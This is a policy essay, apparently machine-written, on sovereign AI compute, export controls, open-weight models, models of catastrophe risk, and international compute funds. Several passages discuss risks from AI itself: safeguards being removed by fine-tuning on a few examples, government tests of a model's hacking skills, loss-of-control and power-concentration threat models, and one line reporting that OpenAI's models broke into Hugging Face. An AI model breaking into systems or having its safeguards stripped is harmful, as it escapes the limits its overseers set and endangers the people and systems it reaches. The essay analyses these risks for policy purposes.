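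Huawei had few AI chips to export in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that the company could make at most 200,000 that year and would deliver most or all of them in China. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but leading Chinese developers also repeatedly name limited compute as a main obstacle to competing with American ones, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Export controls help cause the shortage. They limit Huawei's supply by restricting the machines its suppliers can use, and they raise demand for its chips by leaving Chinese developers with fewer alternatives.

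Chinese cloud companies operate data centres abroad, and CSET mentions Chinese construction of them in Malaysia, Uzbekistan and South Africa. But since October 2023, a Chinese company has needed an American licence to put advanced Nvidia chips in its foreign data centres. These data centres can still offer storage, ordinary computing and AI services that run on weaker chips.

China supplies models more easily than chips. CSET reports that the developer Zhipu markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments. The package combines Chinese models and hardware and runs on the customer's premises. A government that buys it can keep its data in the country but relies on Zhipu for updates. Another Chinese developer, 01.AI, provided direct technical support for Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM. States that only want the models can often download them for free.

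### Open-weight models as insurance

A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if relations with the developer's country break down. The June 2026 shutdown of two hosted models showed why this is useful. Adapting an existing model is also much cheaper than training one. Suppose a university wants a model with 8 billion parameters that works well in Swahili. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 510,000 H100-hours, which cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. Training an existing model further on 10 billion tokens of Swahili takes about 340 H100-hours, which cost less than $700, and even a cluster the size of Cape Town's could do it in an afternoon.

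The university still needs compute to serve the model. If users ask a million questions a day, with 1,500 tokens per question and answer, inference uses as much compute every 20 days as the extra training did. Larger models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a single copy fills the memory of 35 H100s, so running it would take five eight-chip servers, which rent for about $700,000 a year in total. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve that.

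Most state-backed model projects that disclose a base model build on foreign open-weight models. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25 such projects that CNAS tracks. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in five countries, including the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner.

Developers can stop releasing new open-weight models, although they can't take back weights they have already published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter by one of the index's co-authors, notes that Meta called its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. If both companies stop publishing weights, governments could use other open models or train their own.

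More governments are training their own AI models. CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. One of them produced A.X K1, a model from a group led by the South Korean phone company SK Telecom. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed. The group trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $4 million to $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. The weights are free for anyone to use.

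These national models are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS, but some are good enough for specific tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, though the gap can be larger on particular tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. Given 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The institutes had switched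 off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably have got weaker results from them.

Whether a gap like this matters depends on the use. A clinic that summarises patients' notes may never notice it, but a bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do could be at a serious disadvantage.

### The debate over sovereign compute

Supporters of sovereign compute want hospitals, armies and power grids to keep working if a foreign government or company withdraws a service. Some data are also too sensitive to send abroad. Stanford FSI adds that domestic capacity may deter such withdrawals, because cutting a country off achieves less if it can manage without the service. Domestic clusters also give people practice in running large clusters, which is hard to get through a foreign company's cloud service.

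Critics reply that the money goes to the same suppliers. CNAS argues that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may duplicate each other's investments or leave expensive systems underused. Their institutions, Brookings and CEPS, receive donations from American technology companies that could lose business to national clouds, but the low use of India's chips supports the warning about underuse. The hardware also ages quickly, and an H100 bought in 2026 uses a design from 2022.

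Critics are right that a state with its own chips still depends on suppliers, but owning them can be worthwhile. If access is cut off, a state with its own chips and an open-weight model may have years rather than hours to find alternatives. The case is strongest for a modest cluster that hospitals and ministries use all day. It is much weaker for a large training centre in a country with few developers, because the centre may stand idle and will fall behind the frontier anyway.

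Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) object in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that when a chip or cloud company sells a "sovereign" product, it also gets to define what sovereignty means. They compare this with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the 20th century. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil was already in the host country, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Their suggestion that governments should measure how much technology a supplier transfers is still useful. A government could ask, for example, whether local engineers could run a data centre if the supplier left.

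#### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues think almost no country can achieve complete AI sovereignty, because minerals, chips, networks, data and models come from too many places. They propose "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its dependencies at each of these layers, decide which ones it can realistically reduce, and find more than one supplier or partner for the rest. It would also require compatible systems so that it could move its data and software if a supplier failed.

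A health ministry might keep patient records and an open-weight model on local servers, use a hosted model for difficult cases, and test every few months whether the local model can replace the hosted one. Rhodium describes businesses that already divide their work in a similar way.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the idea into a mathematical model. A country chooses a level of openness between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in foreign networks). More openness brings benefits that gradually level off, while the cost of exposure grows steadily. The best level is where one more step of openness adds as much cost as benefit:

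best openness = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g is the size of the benefits from openness, and k is how quickly those benefits level off. p is the harm from exposure, and λ is how much the government minds that harm. With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 10 and λ × p = 1, the best level of openness is 0.4. If an event like the June shutdown doubles the perceived harm, λ × p, the best level falls to 0.15. It reaches zero only if λ × p rises to 5.

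In the model, money spent on data or compute also has diminishing returns, and each helps a country develop its own AI models only if the other is present. This matches India's experience, where chips became available before enough users could put them to work. But the formula doesn't determine how much a government should value sovereignty, and its results depend heavily on that choice.

Managed interdependence is easier for countries with minerals, cheap energy or a large market, because they can ask suppliers for guarantees in return. Stanford FSI cautions that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives, and that it is unclear what states without it could use instead. Nepal, for example, can write good contracts and keep copies of open-weight models, but it can do little to make an American company or government promise continued access.

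### How far export controls explain the spending

Many governments would have spent money on AI infrastructure even without export controls, because they want jobs, data-centre investment and models that handle their languages well. India approved its programme ten months before the Biden administration proposed country caps, and the EU created the legal basis for its AI factories in July 2024, also before the caps. Japan is one of the two largest investors in the index, although its companies could have bought unlimited chips under the AI Diffusion Rule and don't need a licence now.

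Countries on the American licence lists were also hardly more likely than others to join the CNAS index in the first half of 2026. Ten countries entered it for the first time in that period. Three of them (Cambodia, Egypt and Pakistan) were on the lists, which covered about a quarter of the world's countries. The other seven were Nepal, the Philippines, Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic.

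This comparison can miss the effect of fear, since Ghana may worry about future controls even though it faces none today. Tanner and colleagues say that export controls have motivated countries to develop their own capabilities. CNAS similarly attributes the rise in models trained from scratch to governments' concern that foreign providers might cut them off. However, governments have a reason to describe ordinary industrial subsidies as national security measures, so their stated motives are weak evidence.

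Controls probably have more effect on how governments spend than on whether they do. The United Arab Emirates wanted a large AI industry regardless of the controls, but its need for licences led it to accept American operators and to finance data centres in the United States. The June 2026 order may have a stronger effect, because it also affected allies that had never needed a licence. It came too late to explain the 41 projects from the first half of the year, so any response could first appear in CNAS's figures for the second half.

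## The case for concentrating compute and the case for spreading it

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe often want the compute for training frontier models to stay concentrated. Governments and researchers in non-leading states often want compute spread more widely. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the first worries mainly about training, while the second mainly needs compute to run models.

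### The safety case for concentration

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier developer could cause a catastrophe by losing control of a model, or enable one if somebody steals or misuses the model.
2. Each additional frontier developer adds another chance of this happening.
3. Governments can monitor a few developers, help secure them and bring them to an agreement more easily than they can with many.
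4. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute, so whoever controls compute can limit the number of developers.
5. Governments should therefore keep this compute in few hands.

Belfield thinks oversight of frontier AI can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Belfield also reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. Raising two companies to that level would be much easier than raising twenty.

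Some evidence suggests that a small group can reach an agreement. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

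The premises favour having a small number of developers but don't determine which ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate continued private development with little regulation as high-risk for both misuse and loss of control. They rate a single US government project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They prefer an international halt to frontier development, so even strong opponents of spreading frontier AI may not want the US government to have a monopoly.

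People in countries outside the AI frontier would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, since one that began in California could easily reach Nairobi. They would also bear whatever risk the few remaining developers create, and they can't vote in the countries that regulate those developers.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose each of n developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

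total risk = 1 − 0.99^n

This comes to 2% for two developers and 18% for twenty. The risk also builds up over time, reaching 18% after ten years with two developers and 87% with twenty. On these assumptions, limiting the number of developers gains time to make AI safer but doesn't remove the danger.

#### Correlated risks

Frontier developers use similar chips and training methods, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. If all the risk came from shared flaws, twenty developers would be no more dangerous than one. If about half did, the total risk from twenty developers would be 10%.

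Different kinds of catastrophe can be correlated too. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI is unlikely to escape human control, catastrophic misuse may be more likely, because a model that can be reliably controlled is also more useful to an operator with bad aims. Progress on control could therefore make accidents rarer but make it matter more who operates the models.

#### Uneven safety effort

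Suppose nineteen careful developers each have a 0.1% annual risk and one careless developer has a 5% risk. The combined annual risk is 6.8%. Stopping ten of the careful developers would reduce it only to 5.9%, while stopping the careless one would reduce it to 1.9%. A rule that limits the number of developers without identifying the careless one can leave most of the risk in place.

Country tiers are a poor way to identify careless developers. Gupta and Reddie object that the tiers sort states and firms by their place in supply chains and alliances instead of by demonstrated risk. A rich American developer isn't necessarily careful. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

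Safety effort may also fall as the number of competitors grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. But having fewer developers isn't always better in the model, because adding a cautious public developer can improve the outcome.

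Gan models a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have built. With N laboratories sharing the risk equally, each counts only one Nth of the danger its speed adds. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks, by at least

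N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

r is the monthly rate at which the laboratory discounts future gains, κ is how much a head start improves its odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values for three laboratories, the result is about 0.083. If the three moved together under a common rule, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A rule that limits research at all three laboratories would reduce the risk to 6% and lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it, so none of them is a forecast. If the risk with three racing laboratories were 25% instead, the same rule would reduce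 it to 4%.

In Gan's model, fewer laboratories are safer, but three under a binding rule are much safer than two without one. A supporter of concentration can reply that a rule is easier to agree on and enforce when there are fewer parties. Restraint by one laboratory isn't enough in the model, because its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to just 57%.

#### A dominant developer

The basic formula includes accidents but not the chance that a developer with no rivals abuses its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so fewer outside experts could notice if someone had secretly made them loyal to a small group. Forethought's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. It is also unsure whether merging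 would improve security, since one project would be easier to protect but would attract more serious attacks.

Suppose a lone developer has an 8% annual chance of abusing its power, and this chance is divided by the square of the number of developers, giving 2% with two and 0.9% with three. Adding this risk to the independent accident risks gives the last row of this table.

| Annual risk | 1 developer | 2 | 3 | 20 |
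|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 18.2% |
| About half the accident risk shared | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| All the accident risk shared | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Independent accidents plus abuse of power | 8.9% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 18.2% |

With these invented numbers, three developers are safest. If the chance of abuse by a lone developer were 1% instead of 8%, one developer would be slightly safer than two. The best number of developers depends on how likely abuse is compared with accidents, and nobody can measure either well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, supports taking both seriously. Even assuming practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, and likewise for the centralisation of power.

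### Three kinds of access

The risk model counts developers that can train frontier models. Most plans to spread compute wouldn't change that number, because they concern other kinds of access.

- Access to frontier training means having enough chips in one place, for long enough, to train one of the world's most capable models.
- Access to inference means being able to run existing models on chips that one owns or rents. The same chips can usually adapt a model, for instance to a new language.
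- Access to finished models means being able to use models that someone else has trained, either as a hosted service or by downloading the weights.

A Kenyan university with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, and the frontier would be far ahead by then. But it could run 76 copies of a trillion-parameter model or adapt hundreds of small models. Giving it those chips would help Kenyan research a lot without creating another frontier developer.

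### The case for spreading compute

#### Economic development

Most of the economic gain comes from using AI rather than training it at the frontier. A clinic, farm or software company needs a good model it can afford, and prices have fallen quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes warns that training hasn't become cheaper in the same way. A country that can run a cheap foreign model still can't train its own, and may only have replaced a hardware shortage with dependence on a foreign platform.

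Spreading compute can be defended on grounds of fairness as well as growth. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* applies the philosopher Aaron James's argument that trade should offer every participant fair gains. On this view, a chip restriction aimed at China can be unfair to a poor country that suffers from it and did nothing to provoke it. But according to the article, access to compute will probably help mainly where institutions can use it well.

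It also explains why having many competing frontier developers would be wasteful. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs very little, so AI infrastructure tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. A poor country would usually gain more from fair prices and dependable service than from entering that market itself.

#### Defence against attacks

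A bank in Lagos that checks its software for flaws needs prompt access to the best finished models, and perhaps its own inference hardware so that its code stays in the building. It doesn't have to train its own model. Judged by prompt access, the June 2026 order did harm abroad, because approved American institutions regained access to Claude Mythos 5 before foreign partners did.

This argument works better for software than for biology. A bank can patch a flaw within hours of finding it, whereas a new disease may spread for months before anyone has a vaccine. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defence can keep up with biological weapons, which they consider much easier to build than to defend against. A wide release of dangerous biological capabilities may do the most harm in countries with the weakest health systems.

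#### Scientific scrutiny

Outside scientists need more than chat access to check a developer's safety claims. They may need to run thousands of tests, look at a model's internal calculations or retrain parts of it. This takes inference compute and either open weights or special permission from the developer. Gupta and Reddie warn that when evaluators depend on access that a company controls, the company can influence what they examine.

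Some research needs large training runs, such as studies of how dangerous behaviour first appears in very big models. Rival developers are best placed to do this research, and Forethought notes that they also have a motive to expose each other's failures. But a scientist in Chile could contribute by studying records and saved versions of a model from such a run, without Chile hosting one.

#### Local languages

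Developers can adapt an open-weight model to Swahili with little compute. It is harder to collect good text and find speakers to judge the results. Speech and video need more compute than text, but none of this work requires a frontier training run.

#### Protection against coercion

The Cairo Review compares dependence on hosted AI with Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk has said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and the United States has reportedly used this dependence in negotiations.

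More access to a hosted model can deepen this kind of dependence, but local inference hardware and downloaded weights reduce it. Being able to train frontier models adds little further protection if the chips still come from abroad.

#### Political legitimacy

Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) objects to a single government deciding which countries may have advanced chips. It calls for published criteria, a say for the affected states and a way to appeal. More chips wouldn't meet these demands, since a country such as Malaysia could receive every licence it applied for and still have no say in the rules.

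Each argument therefore calls for something different:

| Argument | Frontier training | Inference | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | Rarely needed | Useful | Provides most of the gain |
| Defence | Not needed | Useful for confidential systems | Needs the best models, promptly |
| Scientific scrutiny | Needed for a few questions | Needed for most experiments | Needs weights or special access |
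| Local languages | Not needed | A modest amount | Open weights work best |
| Protection against coercion | Adds little without local chips | Strong if the country owns the chips | Weak if hosted, stronger if downloaded |
| Legitimacy | A say in the rules | A say in the rules | A say in the rules |

A government could accept the whole safety case for keeping frontier training in few hands and still support cheap inference in every country.

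### Where the two cases still conflict

Finished models can be dangerous. Suppose a million people have an unrestricted copy of a very capable model, and each has a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63%. Safeguards that stopped 99% of the attempts would reduce it to about 1%. A developer can maintain such safeguards on a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove them.

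Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues showing that a model's safeguards can be removed with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The method also worked on a closed model, because the developer let customers adapt it through its service. That weakens the case for treating open weights as the only problem. However, a developer can close an adaptation service after discovering an attack but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

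This conflict depends on what the model can do. A translation model that everyone can download poses little catastrophic risk, but a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be a serious danger even if only one developer had trained it. The argument for restricting the second model is not a reason to stop an Indian hospital from running the first.

Large inference centres cause a related problem, because their owners could switch the chips to training. A site with 100,000 H100s that serves Indian users could complete a run at the American threshold in about a month. Customers would notice the interruption, but governments would still want a way to check whether the chips were being used for training. Smaller sites raise less concern about this.

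Cheap access to models doesn't stop a dominant developer from abusing its power, because the developer could keep its best system private and sell weaker ones. Only a strong rival or effective public control would deal with that danger. People who think this is the greatest danger therefore have a reason to want more frontier developers, including some outside the United States.

### Does restriction push users to less governed suppliers?

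Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can increase the risks it is supposed to reduce. People who lose access may use AI secretly, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, which makes their activity harder for authorities to monitor. Gomes expects fewer people to do this if governments offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

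Some users clearly evade restrictions. Gomes cites an American smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. But the smugglers wanted the same American chips and the employees were disobeying their companies, so neither example involves a state that lost access to an American model and switched to a less governed one. Gomes also cites the more than two million models on Hugging Face, but that collection grew while people could download models freely, so its growth doesn't show the effect of restrictions.

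Countries can switch suppliers of finished models. A ministry that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample and American ones 68. Switching chip suppliers is much harder because Huawei has had few chips to export, so a ministry that loses an order for 50,000 Nvidia chips may wait years for anything comparable.

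States choose Chinese models for their price and quality as well as because of American restrictions. Kazakhstan looks like a case of switching in response to restrictions, since it is on the American licence lists and a Chinese developer helped with its national model. But the United Arab Emirates also uses a Chinese open-weight model, and it buys American chips on a large scale. The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is a cleaner test of the effect of restrictions, because the order was sudden and ended after 19 days. Cloud companies' usage records could show how many foreign customers moved to another American model or a Chinese one, and how many came back.

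Even if many users switch, the restriction may still reduce harm. The effect depends on the share of malicious users who switch, multiplied by how dangerous each becomes compared with before. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse, while an open-weight substitute is half as capable but stops none. Each malicious user who switches then does five times as much harm, so the restriction increases total harm if more than 20% of them switch.

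The result is different if the restricted model already had open weights. A malicious user who switches to a weaker open-weight model does less harm, and no monitoring is lost. So the claim that restrictions backfire is strongest for restrictions on well-guarded hosted models and weakest for limits on new open-weight releases, which are Gomes's main subject. Gomes can reply that ordinary users in poorer countries would still lose a useful tool. That loss matters, but it doesn't increase misuse.

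If people evade restrictions, governments could restrict more things at once. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training with checks on cloud customers and controls on who may query a model, what they may ask and how often. This combination would be harder to evade, but it would also extend controls from training to inference and finished models, which the case for access mostly concerns. A Nigerian hospital, for example, has little reason to object to a limit on frontier training in Texas but would care a great deal about limits on its own queries.

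### Can a two-class regime keep consent?

Critics of compute controls sometimes argue that states won't accept permanent second-class status. The best historical test of this claim is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-armed states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they can share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

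Outlook India's *UN nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus amid US Iran clash* puts the treaty's membership at 191 states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Most of the world has stayed in this openly unequal arrangement for almost sixty years, so the claim that such a regime can't last is too strong.

The treaty's members are much less satisfied with it than you would expect from how many there are. In May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over whether the text should single out Iran's nuclear programme. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the United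 States had done so in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. None of the three conferences failed because non-nuclear states revolted against the treaty's division of members into two classes.

Those states did have a grievance in 2026. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but together removed from the draft specific commitments that would have reduced the number and importance of their weapons. Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks and partly to the war in Iran.

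Iran is also a test of whether members will stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards, though the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had earlier found Iran in breach of its obligations. By 13 November, Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran left, it would be hard to tell whether it did so because of the treaty's unequal rules or because of the war.

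The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that states will tolerate a two-class regime for a long time, but that they complain more and cooperate less when the privileged states don't keep their side of the bargain. It's unclear how much of this tolerance is willing, since many members stay because they have a nuclear-armed ally, can't afford a weapons programme or fear sanctions.

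American chip controls are in a weaker position than the treaty. Governments negotiated the treaty and chose to join it, whereas the United States put Malaysia on its licence list without Malaysia's agreement. The treaty also promises benefits to its lower class of members, while a country on the licence list has no general right to compensation or peaceful access. Chip controls depend mainly on America's hold over the supply chain, so a government that rejects them has no agreement to withdraw from and instead looks for another supplier or builds its own chips.

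States also give up more by going without AI than by going without nuclear weapons. Germany became rich without the bomb, but it could hardly stay rich without AI in its factories and offices. If a compute regime restricted only frontier training, a country could still get most of the economic benefit, so its sacrifice would be more like giving up the bomb. If the regime also rationed inference, the sacrifice would be more like giving up electricity.

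An unequal AI regime might be easier to accept than a nuclear one in one respect, because its restrictions needn't be permanent. A bomb design from 1945 is still dangerous, but an AI model that only one company can build today may run on a university's computers in a few years. Governments could relax controls on older capabilities as defences improved. A country that always gets new capabilities late may still resent the arrangement, especially if its competitors use the delay to take over its markets.

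Giving countries in the lower class a say in the rules would increase their consent but somewhat weaken security. Völkerrechtsblog points to the change in 1996 from CoCom, a Cold War group of Western states that controlled exports, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has more members and publishes its control lists. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and a few allies have acted outside it as a result, again leaving most other countries without a say. A compute regime with wider membership would need a voting rule that prevents any single state from blocking every change.

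## Public funds and shared pools of compute

UN officials, governments and researchers have proposed several ways to give poorer countries compute for running and adapting models without asking them to limit their AI development in return. By December 2026 these efforts had produced a new international organisation and some large funding targets, but little compute.

### Chips, time, credits and money

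Suppose a donor wants to spend $10 million on compute for universities in Malawi. If the donor sends chips, the universities control them but need a building, steady electricity and engineers. If the donor rents chips abroad, users can start within days, but they lose access when the contract ends.

A cloud company can instead donate credits, which pay only for its own services. If the company's list price for an H100 is $5 an hour and its competitors charge $2.50, credits with a face value of $10 million buy compute that would cost $5 million elsewhere. The gift may cost the company even less if its chips would otherwise have stood idle. A fund could avoid confusing these amounts by recording credits in chip-hours.

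Money is the most flexible form of support, since a country such as Malawi could also spend it on data or salaries. It can come from government budgets, charities, loans or a levy on technology companies. Most of the international proposals are for money, so nobody can say yet how much compute they would provide.

### The UN's Global Fund for AI

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". UN members then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for options for financing it voluntarily. *Objective 5.9*, a UN progress page, marks this request as completed, but that means only that he submitted a list of options.

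The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable power and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic compute in a university or ministry, a small group of AI professionals and some early projects in fields such as health.

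Guterres suggested that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. For most of them, the document recommends a small local cluster supplemented by cloud services, because private investors can't expect much return there. The fund would also pay for data, skills and national strategies, and would close once it met its goals.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide spending, with advice from independent technical panels. The fund could also tie payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method can work on a large scale. But a country that needs the money to hire its first engineers may struggle to reach a milestone before it gets paid.

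#### Ways to raise the money

Guterres's most novel idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of these transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate.

The UN document compares this with an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. The comparison is a little optimistic, because France, for example, requires airlines to collect its charge, whereas a technology platform could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

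Bonds could provide money sooner. To fund the vaccine alliance Gavi, governments pledge payments over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds at once. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The document calls bonds particularly suitable for data centres. That is true of the buildings and power lines, but a donor that signed a 20-year pledge in 2027 to buy chips could still be paying for them in 2047, long after the recipient had replaced them.

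Creditor governments could also cancel a poor country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI. This would suit training courses and data collection, which the country can pay for in its own currency. It would suit chips less well, because the country would still need dollars to import them.

#### Pledges and related funds

Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the fund at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for it "soon", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. No pledges appear to have become public by late 2026. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related UN network that would share expertise and could arrange donations of compute.

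The fund is also about to lose its main advocate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

American support for a UN fund looks unlikely. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump, speaking at the UN in September, rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He was talking about control, not aid, but a fund run partly by a committee of other governments could easily attract the same objection. At the same meeting, President Macron of France said every region should develop its own computing power.

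Some regional plans are moving faster. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began work in October on a joint initiative that will start in five countries. Its headline figures are also fundraising targets. A $60 billion African fund announced in 2025 is larger, but the UN document warns that several such announcements came without clear sources of money. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 poor, landlocked or small island states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

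### What Delhi and Shanghai offered

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi was the first in its series to meet in a developing country. UN India reports that Guterres used it to call for affordable computing power and described $3 billion as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The summit's declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. The charter doesn't oblige any country to provide chips or computing time.

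The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a similar document from the COP31 climate negotiations, calls access to computing capacity essential for using AI in climate work, but states that its aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations".

China has gone further and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 37 members by August, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out, though the leadership wasn't settled when SESEC wrote.

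WAICO's priorities are training and other capacity building, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The matching service could eventually arrange compute for members, but no commitment to do so has been published so far. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Xi's offers at the Shanghai conference as 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no chips or computing time.

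This is unsurprising, since China is short of AI chips itself and can share models and training much more cheaply. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Schaefer thinks the offer may appeal to governments that can't afford the best American models and don't want to join institutions they had no part in building, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success.

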